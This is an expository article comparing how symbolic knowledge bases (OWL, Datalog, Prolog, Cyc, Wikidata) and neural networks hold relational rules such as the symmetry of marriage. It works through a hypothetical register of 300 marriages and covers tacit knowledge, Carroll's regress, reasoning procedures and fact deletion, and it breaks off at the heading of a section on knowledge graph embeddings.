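# Axioms and relations in symbolic knowledge bases and in neural networks

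## What it means for a system to hold a fact or a rule

A symbolic knowledge base is a stored set of facts and general rules written in a formal language, with a program, called a reasoner, that derives what follows from them. The expert systems of the 1980s worked this way, and many databases in medicine, commerce and web search still do. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks.

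Symbolic knowledge bases and neural networks can both answer questions about who is married to whom, but they differ in how they handle a simple inference. A person who reads that Ada's spouse is Ben immediately knows that Ben's spouse is Ada. A knowledge base draws this conclusion because somebody wrote a rule that licenses it. Nobody writes such a rule into a neural network, and training may or may not produce something that has the same effect. Anyone who has to add such a rule to a system, locate it, change a fact it governs, audit the system or prove that the rule always holds needs to know what "holding a rule" means in each case.

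### Facts, relations and axioms

In a knowledge base, a fact is a statement that one entity stands in a named relation to another. The usual notation is a triple: (Ada, spouse, Ben) means that Ada is Ben's spouse, and (Ada, parent, Carl) means that Ada is Carl's parent. Order matters, since (Carl, parent, Ada) would mean that Carl is Ada's parent, which is false in this family.

An axiom is a general statement held true of all entities, from which further facts follow. For example, "If x is the spouse of y, then y is the spouse of x" applies to all current and future couples. A knowledge base entails any statement that must be true if everything in the knowledge base is true. The spouse axiom and the fact (Ada, spouse, Ben) together entail (Ben, spouse, Ada).

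A few patterns cover much of what people want to state about relations. In the formulas below, r, s and t stand for relations and x, y and z for any entities; ⇒ means "if … then", ⇔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| Property | Formula | Family example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | (x, r, y) ⇒ (y, r, x) | If Ada is the spouse of Ben, Ben is the spouse of Ada |
| Asymmetry | (x, r, y) ⇒ ¬(y, r, x) | If Ada is a parent of Carl, Carl is not a parent of Ada |
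| Inversion | (x, r, y) ⇔ (y, s, x) | Ada is a parent of Carl exactly when Carl is a child of Ada |
| Transitivity | (x, r, y) ∧ (y, r, z) ⇒ (x, r, z) | An ancestor of Ada's ancestor is an ancestor of Ada |
| Composition | (x, r, y) ∧ (y, s, z) ⇒ (x, t, z) | If Dora is a sister of Ada and Ada is a parent of Carl, Dora is an aunt of Carl |

Symmetry is the special case of inversion in which a relation is its own inverse, and transitivity is the special case of composition in which all three relations are the same. A relation that isn't symmetric is asymmetric only if it never holds in both directions. "Brother" holds in both directions between Tom and his brother Sam but in only one between Tom and his sister Ann, so it is neither symmetric nor asymmetric. Unlike the other properties in the table, asymmetry adds no positive facts to a knowledge base and only rules some out.

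Axioms can have consequences together that nobody intended. Suppose someone declares "sibling" to be both symmetric and transitive. From (Ada, sibling, Ben), symmetry gives (Ben, sibling, Ada), and transitivity then combines the two into (Ada, sibling, Ada), which makes Ada her own sibling.

### A register of 300 marriages

A hypothetical register lists 1,000 people, including 300 married couples. The clerk records each marriage once, in whichever order the names came up, so the register holds 300 triples. If nobody has more than one spouse, 600 people are married, so 600 questions of the form "Who is the spouse of …?" have an answer.

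A program that only looks for triples beginning with the person asked about can answer 300 of the 600 questions. With the symmetry axiom and a reasoner that applies it, the program can answer all 600 from 301 stored statements. A system without the axiom needs to store 600 associations, one for each direction of each marriage.

Symmetry can reduce the number of stored facts by at most half. Transitivity can save more, since nine parent facts are enough to derive 45 ancestor facts in a line of ten generations. The main benefit of the symmetry axiom is that it covers new cases. When a 301st couple marries, the clerk enters one triple and the system can immediately answer both questions. In the system with 600 separate associations, someone or something has to supply the new marriage twice, and if the second entry is missing, the system can't derive it from the other 600.

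### How a language model comes to give an answer

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, whose output goes to the next layer. Once the architecture has fixed how the units connect, the parameters determine what the network computes.

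A language model is a network that takes a piece of text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. An embedding layer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A stack of blocks then processes these lists. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second layer, the multilayer perceptron, transforms the result. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example input "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which a trained model's most probable continuation is "Paris". To produce longer texts, the program chooses a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

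Training starts from parameters with no useful content. The procedure takes a stretch of real text, say "Ada is married to Ben", and feeds in "Ada is married to". Suppose the network gives "Ben" a probability of 0.02. As *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes the cycle, training now brings in the token that in fact came next, computes a loss and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The usual loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token, here −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Calculus gives, for every parameter θ, the slope of L with respect to it, and the procedure moves each one a small step downhill:

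θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Afterwards "Ben" might have a probability of 0.03 and the loss might be 3.5. Then comes the next stretch of text, and so on through a large part of the internet. A further stage, fine-tuning, uses example conversations and ratings to make the answers more useful to people.

The loss in this example depends only on how the network predicts the token after "Ada is married to", not on how it would answer "Who is Ben's spouse?". If the training text states many other marriages in both directions, learning a regularity that links the directions would lower the loss, and the network may learn it. But if the text states every marriage once, as the clerk does, next-token training does not directly favour learning such a regularity. Language models trained on a fact in one direction often fail to answer the question in the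 other, which is known as the reversal curse.

There is still a general reason to expect networks to learn regularities. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) point out that a language model has too few parameters to memorise its training data, so it must compress the data to predict well. Rules help with this. Storing 300 marriages and the rule that marriage is symmetric takes less room than storing 600 separate associations, one for each spouse. However, they acknowledge that text can be compressed in many ways, only some of which match the structure of the world it describes.

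### Format, origin, force and place

People often put the contrast between knowledge bases and neural networks as "rules versus statistics" or "hand-coded versus learned". These phrases run together four distinctions:

- Format: whether a rule takes the form of a sentence in some formal language or is spread over numbers.
- Origin: whether people wrote it or a program learned it from data.
- Force: whether the system applies it without exception or only tends to follow it.
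- Place: whether it sits in the data or in the program that uses the data.

Whether people wrote a fact or rule, whether it holds without exception, and whether it is stored as data are three separate questions. They are easy to confuse because the answer to all three is yes for a textbook knowledge base and no for a textbook neural network.

Take format and origin. A rule-mining program goes through a large set of facts, counts how often one pattern accompanies another and writes down the patterns that pass some threshold. Given a register in which clerks entered most marriages from both sides, it might find that (y, spouse, x) accompanies (x, spouse, y) in 96 per cent of cases, and store the symmetry of "spouse" as a sentence with 0.96 attached. Nobody wrote that rule, yet anyone can read it. (The figure is also a warning about mined rules: it measures how thorough the clerks were, since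 marriage itself has no exceptions to symmetry.)

Written rules can also be translated into the parameters of a neural network. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik used KBANN, a method that does this. They explain that the rules need be neither complete nor correct, because ordinary training can refine them. The trained network is then translated back into rules that an expert can read. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik tested this on problems from molecular biology and found that the extracted rules closely reproduced the network's accuracy. The extracted rules thus came partly from the original rules and partly from training. Because these networks began as translations of rules, the result is weak evidence that anyone could extract rules from a language model in the same way.

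A rule's force is also independent of its format. The mined rule above is a sentence, but its force is only statistical. A network that scores a possible couple by multiplying the two people's embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products contains only numbers, yet it always gives the same score in either order. A rule that is applied without exception can still be false. A knowledge base that declares "brother" symmetric will always apply the axiom, so from "Tom is Ann's brother" it will wrongly conclude that Ann is Tom's brother.

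The distinction people most easily overlook is whether a rule is in the stored data or in the code that uses it. Instead of adding a symmetry axiom to the register, a programmer can write a search routine that looks for a name in both columns. The system can then answer all 600 questions, but an inspector who reads all the stored data will find no symmetry rule. This distinction is hard to apply to a neural network, because the parameters it stores also do the computing.

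| Case | Format | Origin | Force | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry axiom in the register | Sentence | Written | Exceptionless | Data |
| Mined rule with 0.96 attached | Sentence | Learned | Statistical | Data |
| Routine that searches both columns | Program code | Written | Exceptionless | Program |
| KBANN network after training | Numbers | Written, then revised by training | May admit exceptions | Parameters |
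| Regularity in a language model | Numbers | Learned | Statistical | Parameters |

### Explicit, tacit and merely conforming

The philosopher Martin Davies asked in 1990 what it takes for a neural network to know a rule, and distinguished three cases. A system knows a rule explicitly when it contains a representation of the rule and uses it to get from input to output. It merely conforms to a rule when its behaviour matches the rule, whatever happens inside the system. Tacit knowledge is the intermediate case, in which the system does not represent the rule but has an internal structure that corresponds to it and causes the behaviour.

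Behaviour alone does not show which rule a system holds, if any. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs, whose behaviour may fit "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same worry about grammar in 1970, asking what makes one set of rules the right one if several sets describe what a speaker does and the speaker represents none of them.

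Three machines could all answer the 600 questions about the register correctly but differ in how they handle symmetry. The first stores 300 facts and an axiom, so it knows symmetry explicitly. The second stores a table of 600 entries, so its answers only conform to the rule. The third is a network that uses the same component to reverse the marriage relation for every couple, so it knows symmetry tacitly. Questions about the 300 couples can't distinguish these machines, but damaging their parts can. Damaging one table entry makes one answer wrong, whereas damaging the network's shared component should affect all 300 reverse answers together. Interventions of this kind are Budding's reply to Quine.

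Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The first, semantic description, is that inputs and outputs have a meaning. The second, causal systematicity, is that cases that belong together in meaning run through a shared causal process. The third, syntactic structure, is that the inputs that belong together share a property that triggers that process. He thought neural networks failed the third condition. In a symbolic system the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs, but a network's pattern of activation for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Davies argued that without a shared property to trigger it, a shared process cannot be relied on either.

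Budding relaxes this condition to argue that language models could have tacit knowledge after all. Embeddings place words of similar meaning close together, and she argues that this closeness can do the steering that Davies assigned to an identical property. As evidence for the shared process itself, she cites a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who altered parameters in the middle layers of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model also gave the new answer when the question was paraphrased, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same, which is what one would expect if a single structure produced the answer however the question was phrased.

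Closeness may not be enough, because two inputs can lie near each other and still lead to different outputs. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. The example covers only that model, but it means that whether similar questions share a process should be tested case by case rather than inferred from the architecture. Budding herself calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always generalise, the model was an early one (GPT-J), and Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits at other locations worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether Meng and colleagues had found where the fact is stored.

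The experiment is also limited as evidence about relational rules, because it tested single facts in different wordings. Budding counts representations of facts among the "semantic rules" she discusses, so a network that used one structure for every way of asking where the Eiffel Tower is would have tacit knowledge of that fact. Tacit knowledge of symmetry requires a structure that all 300 marriages share, and an edit that survives paraphrase does not establish that such a structure exists.

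The closest thing to such evidence in this literature comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues, whose work Yildirim and Paul review, trained a small language model on randomly generated sequences of moves. They could read the state of the whole board from the model's internal activations, and when they changed the state encoded there, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match. However, Othello has an 8-by-8 board, and training used more than a million examples. It is unknown whether ordinary text samples family relations, or anything else, as densely.

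Some philosophers object to using the word "knowledge" here at all. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues, partly from the way training works, that language models lack even implicit beliefs about what words mean. Budding sets that dispute aside, and her claim about causal structure could hold even if the objectors are right. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) argues that the question of what is tacit also arises for systems whose every operation can be inspected. Lewis Carroll had found a version of that question in logic itself.

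### Carroll's regress

In 1895 the journal *Mind* printed a short dialogue by the author of *Alice in Wonderland*. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, it drew no response in his lifetime and is now a classic text in the philosophy of logic. The Tortoise in Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* accepts two premises from Euclid, that things equal to the same are equal to each other and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same, and then declines to accept that the two sides are equal to each other. The same game works with a marriage:

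(A) If x is the spouse of y, then y is the spouse of x.
(B) Ada is the spouse of Ben.
(Z) Ben is the spouse of Ada.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise tells him to write that down as C and accepts it, but still waits for a reason to accept Z. Achilles writes down another conditional, D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps and have several million left.

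Each new sentence only adds another premise, and premises alone can't perform an inference, however many there are. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the standard conclusion that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. These rules are exact mechanisms for getting from assumptions to consequences. The basic one is modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q".

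A register file with 300 marriages and a symmetry axiom cannot be used to answer reverse questions until a reasoner reads the axiom, matches it against a stored triple and produces the reversed one. Adding modus ponens to the file as a 302nd statement would not help, because some program would then have to apply that statement. The reasoner's source code spells out the step, but that code is also text and does nothing until a processor runs it. The regress ends at circuits that switch correctly without containing any statement of how to switch.

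A symbolic reasoner also has rules that are implicit in its code rather than written as axioms. This implicit part is small, however, and works the same way for every relation. The code that reverses "spouse" also reverses "sibling", so an engineer who has checked it once need not check it again for each new axiom. In a language model, the mechanism that connects the two directions of a marriage may or may not also connect two siblings, and nobody can tell which by just looking at the parameters.

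## Stating symmetry in a knowledge base and drawing its consequences

A register's symmetry axiom has no effect until someone writes it in a language that the reasoner accepts and the reasoner applies it. Engineers organise the reasoning in several ways, which differ in how much the system stores, whether the program stops, and what happens when somebody deletes a marriage record.

### One axiom in three languages

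In first-order logic, the symmetry of marriage takes the form

∀x ∀y (spouse(x, y) → spouse(y, x))

where ∀ means "for all", → means "if … then", and spouse(x, y) is another way of writing the triple (x, spouse, y). An entry in a mathematics wiki, nLab's *symmetric relation*, gives a shorter version: a relation R is symmetric if R ⊆ Rᵒᵖ, where Rᵒᵖ contains every pair in R turned round. Turning round both sides of the inclusion gives Rᵒᵖ ⊆ R, so the two sets are equal. That is why a one-way "if" is enough, and nobody has to write "exactly when".

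The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes OWL, the Web Ontology Language, for stating axioms about entities and relations. Its current version, OWL 2, has a ready-made axiom for symmetry:

SymmetricObjectProperty( :spouse )

An object property is a relation between two entities, rather than between an entity and a value such as a date of birth. A relation to a value cannot sensibly be reversed, so Enola.dev's *owl:SymmetricProperty* (2002), a copy of the vocabulary entry, lists symmetric properties as a subclass of object properties.

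The W3C specification defines the axiom's meaning through interpretations. An interpretation consists of a set of things and assigns to each relation name a set of ordered pairs of those things. It satisfies the axiom if, whenever the set assigned to "spouse" contains (x, y), that set also contains (y, x). A knowledge base entails a statement if every interpretation that satisfies the whole knowledge base also satisfies the statement. Every interpretation that satisfies both the axiom and (Ada, spouse, Ben) also satisfies (Ben, spouse, Ada), so the knowledge base entails it.

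Datalog is a simpler rule language, which Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2017), in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, describe as widely used in modern information systems. A Datalog rule has conditions on the left and a single conclusion on the right:

spouse(x, y) → spouse(y, x)

This Datalog rule looks like the first-order formula without its quantifiers, but it supports fewer conclusions. From the first-order axiom and the statement that Ben is not Ada's spouse, it follows that Ada is not Ben's. Plain Datalog can express neither statement, because its facts are all positive. It is still enough for much of OWL. Hu and colleagues note that Datalog can capture OWL 2 RL, a restricted version of OWL 2, so a Datalog engine can reason over any knowledge base that stays within OWL 2 RL.

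Writing the axiom by hand can introduce mistakes. There is an example on the page SUMO's *inverse* in a University of Ottawa copy of the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, a large general vocabulary. The English gloss defines symmetry correctly, but the formula under it implies that the relation holds between the second entity and itself. Applied to the register, the formula would make Ben his own spouse instead of Ada's. The error may be only in that copy, but a reasoner would accept the formula because it is well formed. OWL's ready-made axiom prevents this mistake because the user supplies only the name of the relation.

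### Deriving everything in advance

When queries need fast answers, Datalog systems usually compute and store every consequence of the facts and rules in advance. Hu and colleagues call the stored set the materialisation.

For the register, the engine starts with the 300 triples that the clerk entered. In the first round it matches the symmetry rule against each of them and produces 300 reversed triples, all new. In the second round it matches the rule against only these new triples, since it has already processed the others. This yields the original 300 again, which the store already holds. The computation ends when a round produces no new facts, so it stops here, and the materialisation contains 600 triples. The engine can now answer "Who is the spouse of Ben?" by looking up triples that begin with Ben.

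The procedure always ends because plain Datalog rules never introduce new entities. With 1,000 people there are only a million ordered pairs, so the engine eventually runs out of new facts. If rules can do arithmetic, the procedure may never end. For example, a rule that adds up distances along a route, like one Hu and colleagues use, would keep deriving longer distances on a circular route.

Symmetry can at most double the number of facts, but it is usually stated together with other axioms. In *On the Benefits of OWL-based Knowledge Graphs for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, Herron, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde applied OWL reasoning to descriptions of photographs, in which people had noted relations such as (dog, wear, jacket) rather haphazardly. They stated which of 70 relations were symmetric or transitive, and which were inverses or special cases of one another. One version of these axioms multiplied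 the relations per image by 2.5 on average, so axioms other than symmetry must account for part of the growth.

### Deriving an answer when the question comes

Prolog, a programming language from the 1970s, starts from the question instead. A register with one marriage looks like this in Prolog, where lower-case names are entities, capitalised names are variables and ":-" means "if":

```
spouse(ada, ben).
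spouse(X, Y) :- spouse(Y, X).
```

Given the query `spouse(ben, Who)`, Prolog tries the statements from top to bottom. The fact `spouse(ada, ben)` doesn't match, because its first argument is ada. The symmetry rule does match, and Prolog uses it to swap the arguments. The new query, `spouse(Who, ben)`, matches the fact, so Who is ada. If the user asks for further answers, Prolog applies the rule to `spouse(Who, ben)` as well, which produces the original query. Prolog then repeats the cycle and can return ada again and again without end.

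Prolog never answers the question about Carl, who isn't married. No fact matches, so Prolog swaps the two arguments forever. If the rule comes before the facts, Prolog never reaches the facts, even for the question about Ben. The program still entails exactly the right facts in every case, and the only problem is how Prolog searches for them.

The forum thread *Tabling doesn't work in 8.4.0?* shows such a failure in SWI-Prolog, a free version of the language. A program meant to find railway connections from Amsterdam kept calling the same question inside itself until it was more than six million calls deep and hit a memory limit of one gigabyte. The user had left out two characters in the line that should have switched on tabling, the standard fix for such loops.

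With tabling, Prolog keeps a table of answers for each question it has begun. According to the SWI-Prolog manual, when a question leads back to itself, the system suspends the repeated call and resumes it later with answers from the table. For Ben, the steps are as follows:

1. Prolog opens a table for `spouse(ben, Who)`, finds no matching fact, and applies the rule.
2. It opens a second table for `spouse(Who, ben)`, and the fact supplies ada.
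3. The rule now leads back to `spouse(ben, Who)`. A table for it already exists, so Prolog suspends this call.
4. The answer ada passes from the second table to the first, and Prolog resumes the suspended call with it. This produces only ada again, which is already in the second table.
5. Nothing new can arrive, so Prolog closes both tables and returns ada once.

Carl's question ends the same way, with two empty tables and the answer "no". Tabling uses extra memory. The manual warns that stored answers do not update automatically when the facts behind them change, and recommends tabling for rules about a static world.

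A programmer can also avoid the loop in any version of Prolog by storing the clerk's entries under a different name:

```
spouse(X, Y) :- married(X, Y).
spouse(X, Y) :- married(Y, X).
```

The register then stores `married(ada, ben)` and no `spouse` facts. Each question about a spouse requires two look-ups in `married`, and neither rule refers back to `spouse`, so the search cannot loop. The weakness is that every marriage has to be recorded in `married`. If another rule derives `spouse` facts from, say, tax records, those facts hold in only one direction until somebody changes that rule too.

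### Declarations and special code in Cyc

Cyc is a knowledge base of everyday knowledge that a research consortium began in 1984 and the company Cycorp has developed since 1994. Cover Pages' *Upper CYC Ontology flat file* reproduces the part of its vocabulary that Cycorp released in 1997. An engineer declares a relation symmetric by placing it in the category SymmetricBinaryPredicate, much as in OWL. This category is for relations that hold in reverse whenever they hold, such as siblings, teammates, connectedTo and bordersOn. The category's entry gives that if-then condition only as an English comment, and its formal statements only put the category under broader ones. A reasoner can't execute a comment, so an axiom elsewhere or the engine's code has to supply the inference.

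Cycorp's *MELD features* (1998), a guide to the formal language used for Cyc, allows an engine to handle symmetry in code by reordering the arguments of symmetric relations such as "sibling", provided that the result is logically equivalent. For example, the engine could store each pair of siblings in alphabetical order and sort the names in each question before looking them up. "Is Ben a sibling of Ada?" and "Is Ada a sibling of Ben?" would then become the same question, so the engine would need neither a second fact nor a rule that might loop. To list all of Ben's siblings, it would still have to look for his name in both positions. The guide allows this shortcut but doesn't require it, so we can't tell from the guide how Cyc itself handles "sibling".

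Cyc uses special code for some relations. Cycorp describes modules that speed up searches over its most used transitive relations and over disjointWith, which is symmetric because if no cat is a dog, no dog is a cat. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) reports that Cyc has more than 1,000 such special-purpose reasoners because a general theorem prover was hopelessly slow. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but academic work has taken a similar approach. *Modular Materialisation of Datalog Programs* (2018) gives separate groups of rules their own functions for adding, deleting and restoring facts within one engine.

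### Symmetry as a check

So far, the system has used the symmetry axiom to add missing facts. It can instead use the same axiom as a check, reporting a missing reverse fact as an error for a person to resolve.

Wikidata, the public database of facts behind many Wikipedia pages, has moved from declaring relations symmetric to checking entries for symmetry. It has an item for declaring a relation symmetric, which WikiDP's *symmetric property (Q18647518)* lists as equivalent to OWL's symmetric property, but the item's usage note now directs editors to a "symmetric constraint" instead. If Ada's entry gives Ben as her spouse and Ben's entry doesn't give Ada, the constraint produces a warning but doesn't add the missing statement, so somebody has to add it.

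The reverse of a fact is not always obvious. *Check “symmetric” and “inverse” constraints on qualifiers and references?*, a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' task list, concerns awards. If person A received an award together with person B, B should have received it together with A. But "together with B" is a note attached to the statement that A received the award. The check therefore has to look for a second statement, that B received the award, with its own note naming A, rather than just swap A and B within one triple. The request leaves the precise meaning of such a constraint open.

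Organisations that keep their data in the W3C's formats can use SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, for such checks. Zazuko's *dash:SymmetricConstraintComponent* documents a ready-made symmetry check from DASH, an extension of SHACL. Plain SHACL can also check symmetry by requiring that the people listed in the register as a person's spouses are the same as the people who have that person listed as a spouse. For Ada, one of these groups contains Ben and the other is empty, so the check fails.

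If an OWL reasoner adds the missing reverse facts before SHACL checks the register, the check can't fail. Whether symmetry works better as an inference rule or a constraint depends on how the data was entered. If a clerk enters each marriage once by design, the inference rule is the right choice, because a constraint would produce 300 unnecessary warnings. If two registry offices each report the marriages of their own residents, the second report is independent evidence. Suppose one office enters (Ada, spouse, Ben) and the other enters (Ben, spouse, Cleo). A reasoner would add (Ben, spouse, Ada) and (Cleo, spouse, Ben), leaving Ben with two spouses, while a constraint would flag the discrepancy for someone to investigate.

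### Open and closed worlds

OWL can't report the missing fact because it makes the open-world assumption, under which a statement that the knowledge base doesn't entail may still be true. If the register has no spouse for Carl, an OWL reasoner leaves open whether he is married. Prolog makes the closed-world assumption and treats whatever it can't derive as false, so it answers that Carl is unmarried. SHACL checks whether the triples are in the data.

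In the example of Ben's two spouses, suppose the register also has an axiom that nobody has more than one spouse. An OWL reasoner then derives that Ada and Cleo are the same person, because OWL doesn't assume that different names belong to different people. It finds a contradiction only if another statement says that Ada and Cleo are distinct. Herron and colleagues point out that a system can use an OWL reasoner's ability to find contradictions to reject a new triple that would make the knowledge base inconsistent. This check doesn't detect missing triples, because a missing triple doesn't contradict any statement.

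Closed-world reasoning can also give wrong answers if rules are applied in the wrong order. Datalog allows "not" in the conditions of a rule, so a programmer can define a single person as someone who has no spouse. If the engine applied this definition before reversing the 300 marriages, it would find a spouse for only 300 people and call the other 700 single, though 300 of them are married. Datalog engines prevent this by arranging relations in layers, or strata. As Hu and colleagues explain, a relation that appears under "not" must belong to a lower layer than the conclusion. The engine therefore finishes "spouse", including the reversals, before it starts on "single", and correctly finds 400 single people.

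### Siblings who are their own siblings

The standard mistake with these axioms is to declare the sibling relation both symmetric and transitive, which made Ada her own sibling in the previous section. The same happens to everyone who has a sibling. From two recorded facts linking three siblings, the engine derives all nine ordered pairs, but only the six that pair two different people are correct.

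For some relations this does no harm. SUMO classifies *familyRelation*, which holds between members of a family, as an equivalence relation, meaning that it is symmetric, transitive and reflexive, so everyone is related to themselves. That is reasonable for "belongs to the same family as" but wrong for "sibling". The obvious repair is to also declare "sibling" irreflexive, so that nobody is their own sibling.

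The repair fails in ordinary logic. The irreflexivity axiom states that the pair (Ada, Ada) is false, but the other two axioms still entail that it is true. The knowledge base therefore contradicts itself as soon as the register contains a single sibling fact.

OWL 2 DL, the version of OWL for which some procedure can answer every question in finite time, rules out the combination before any facts are added. It allows irreflexivity only for "simple" relations, and a transitive relation isn't simple. The restriction exists to preserve that guarantee, called decidability. It is known to be necessary for axioms that count, such as "at most one", because reasoning becomes undecidable when they are combined freely with transitive relations. SROIQ, the logic underlying OWL 2, also applies the restriction to irreflexivity, but its designers did not show that decidability requires it there.

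The ban removes no useful option for siblings, because the three axioms could not work together anyway. But "ancestor" is both transitive and irreflexive, and OWL 2 DL has no direct way to declare both.

A better repair is to derive siblings from parents:

parent(p, x) ∧ parent(p, y) ∧ x ≠ y → sibling(x, y)

The condition x ≠ y prevents Ada from being her own sibling. In OWL, where two names may refer to one person, someone has to state that x and y differ. Symmetry needs no axiom here, because swapping x and y leaves the conditions unchanged. The rule also avoids an error in the transitivity axiom. If Ada and Ben share only a mother, and Ben and Cleo share only a father, Ada and Cleo may have no parent in common.

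### Rules with weights

Some relations are symmetric only as a rule of thumb. People who name someone as a friend are usually, but not always, named in return. Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, attaches a weight to each first-order formula and makes situations that violate it less probable instead of impossible. The probability of a complete situation is proportional to

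exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of formula i and nᵢ is the number of cases in which the formula holds. Take a knowledge base whose only formula is symmetry, with weight w, and suppose that Ada names Ben as a friend. If Ben also names Ada, the formula holds in one more case than if he doesn't, which makes that situation eʷ times as probable. The probability that he names her is therefore eʷ / (eʷ + 1). A weight of 3.18 gives 0.96, the figure attached to the mined marriage rule in the previous section, and as the weight grows the formula approaches an ordinary axiom. For marriage, which has no exceptions to symmetry, any finite weight is too low.

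### Deleting a marriage

Suppose the clerk entered Ada and Ben's marriage by mistake and now deletes (Ada, spouse, Ben) from the register. The system must also delete the derived fact (Ben, spouse, Ada), or the next run of the symmetry rule will use it to restore the deleted entry. To prevent this, systems record which facts people entered and which ones the engine derived.

The engine could discard all the derived facts and derive them again, but on a large knowledge base that takes a lot of computation. The Delete/Rederive algorithm, which Hu and colleagues trace to 1993, instead deletes a fact and everything that depends on it, then restores any deleted fact that still has support. Here it deletes (Ada, spouse, Ben) and the fact that depends on it, (Ben, spouse, Ada). It then checks whether anyone entered either fact independently or whether a rule still derives it from the remaining facts.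 Neither fact has such support, so both stay deleted and 598 facts remain.

If the clerk had entered the marriage twice, once from each side, and deleted only one entry, both facts would still hold afterwards because the remaining entry entails them. The algorithm would again delete both facts at first. During the check, it would restore (Ben, spouse, Ada), which has its own entry, and the symmetry rule would then derive (Ada, spouse, Ben) from it. To remove the marriage, the clerk would have to delete both entries.

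A related algorithm, Backward/Forward, looks for other support before it deletes a fact. A third method, counting, seems simpler than either but fails on symmetric relations. It stores with each fact the number of ways the system has obtained it, lowers the number when one of these disappears, and deletes the fact when the number reaches zero. (Ada, spouse, Ben) has a count of two, one from the clerk's entry and one from reversing (Ben, spouse, Ada), which has a count of one. When the clerk deletes the entry, the first count falls only to one. Each fact now supports the other, so the system keeps both even though no remaining entry supports them.

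Hu and colleagues explain that Counting works only for rules that aren't recursive, and a rule that derives "spouse" from "spouse" is recursive. The separate `married` relation that stopped Prolog's loop also solves this problem. Each `spouse` fact is then derived directly from the clerk's entry and has a count of one, which falls to zero when the entry is removed. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, instead record the reasons for each derived belief and keep the belief only if its reasons lead back to premises without going in a circle.

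Deletion can take far more work than the original derivation. In an example adapted from Hu and colleagues, two people are colleagues if they share an employer. There are 1,000 firms, each of which employs Ben and one other person. Deriving all the colleagues takes a few thousand steps. If everyone except Ben then leaves, Delete/Rederive has to check, for each person who left, whether some firm still employs both that person and Ben. Each check may run through all 1,000 of Ben's employers, so the deletion can take about a million steps. Hu and colleagues combine the older algorithms with counts to avoid many of these checks, and report that the combinations are usually much faster, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

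Besides changing facts, someone may withdraw the symmetry axiom itself, in which case 300 derived triples lose their support at once. *ZodiacEdge* (2023) describes a Datalog engine that updates its stored facts when either the data or the rules change, and reports that most earlier work handles only changes to the data.

### Choosing what to give up

Now suppose that Ben writes in to say that he isn't Ada's spouse. The clerk can't delete (Ben, spouse, Ada), because nobody entered it. It follows from (Ada, spouse, Ben) and the symmetry axiom, and will keep following until one of them is removed. Ben's letter, the entry and the axiom can't all be true, but logic doesn't determine which to reject. Longer derivations leave more options for what to reject. In the line of ten generations, the conclusion that the first person is an ancestor of the tenth depends on nine parent facts and the rules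 for "ancestor", and giving up any one of these would remove it.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson founded the theory of belief revision with a 1985 paper on such choices. They set conditions for giving up a belief rationally. For instance, the remaining beliefs must no longer entail the one given up, and must not include anything new. Many outcomes satisfy the conditions, so the theory also ranks statements by how reluctant one is to give them up. This ranking is called entrenchment.

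Ranking the axiom above any single entry seems sensible for marriages, but it fails for the knowledge base from the previous section that declares "brother" symmetric. If Ann objects that she is not Tom's brother, a system that always protects its axioms will delete the true fact that Tom is her brother and keep the false axiom. Datalog systems that maintain a materialisation mostly let the user decide whether to delete an entry or change a rule. Tools that list the statements behind an unwanted consequence can help the user decide, but they can't determine which statement to change.

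Cyc postpones the choice by allowing contradictions between different parts of the knowledge base. Its statements belong to contexts called microtheories, and Cycorp requires consistency only locally. When statements conflict, the system collects arguments for and against a conclusion and weighs them in the current context. The 1998 guide gives "a person has at most one spouse" as an example of a formula that is presumably true by default in some contexts. According to the guide, a fact in one microtheory and a rule in another generally don't combine unless one microtheory has access to the other. So if an engineer puts the axiom that "spouse" is symmetric in the wrong microtheory, the axiom won't apply to the marriages it was written for, even though it is correct.

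## Building symmetry into a network by design

An engineer can make a neural network treat "spouse" as symmetric by choosing the formula it computes, although the network has no place to state the axiom explicitly. Some formulas give (Ada, spouse, Ben) and (Ben, spouse, Ada) the same result whatever parameter values the network learns. This is easiest to see in knowledge graph embeddings, which are small models that learn from a set of triples, such as the marriage register, and then estimate which other triples are true.

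### Scoring every possible fact

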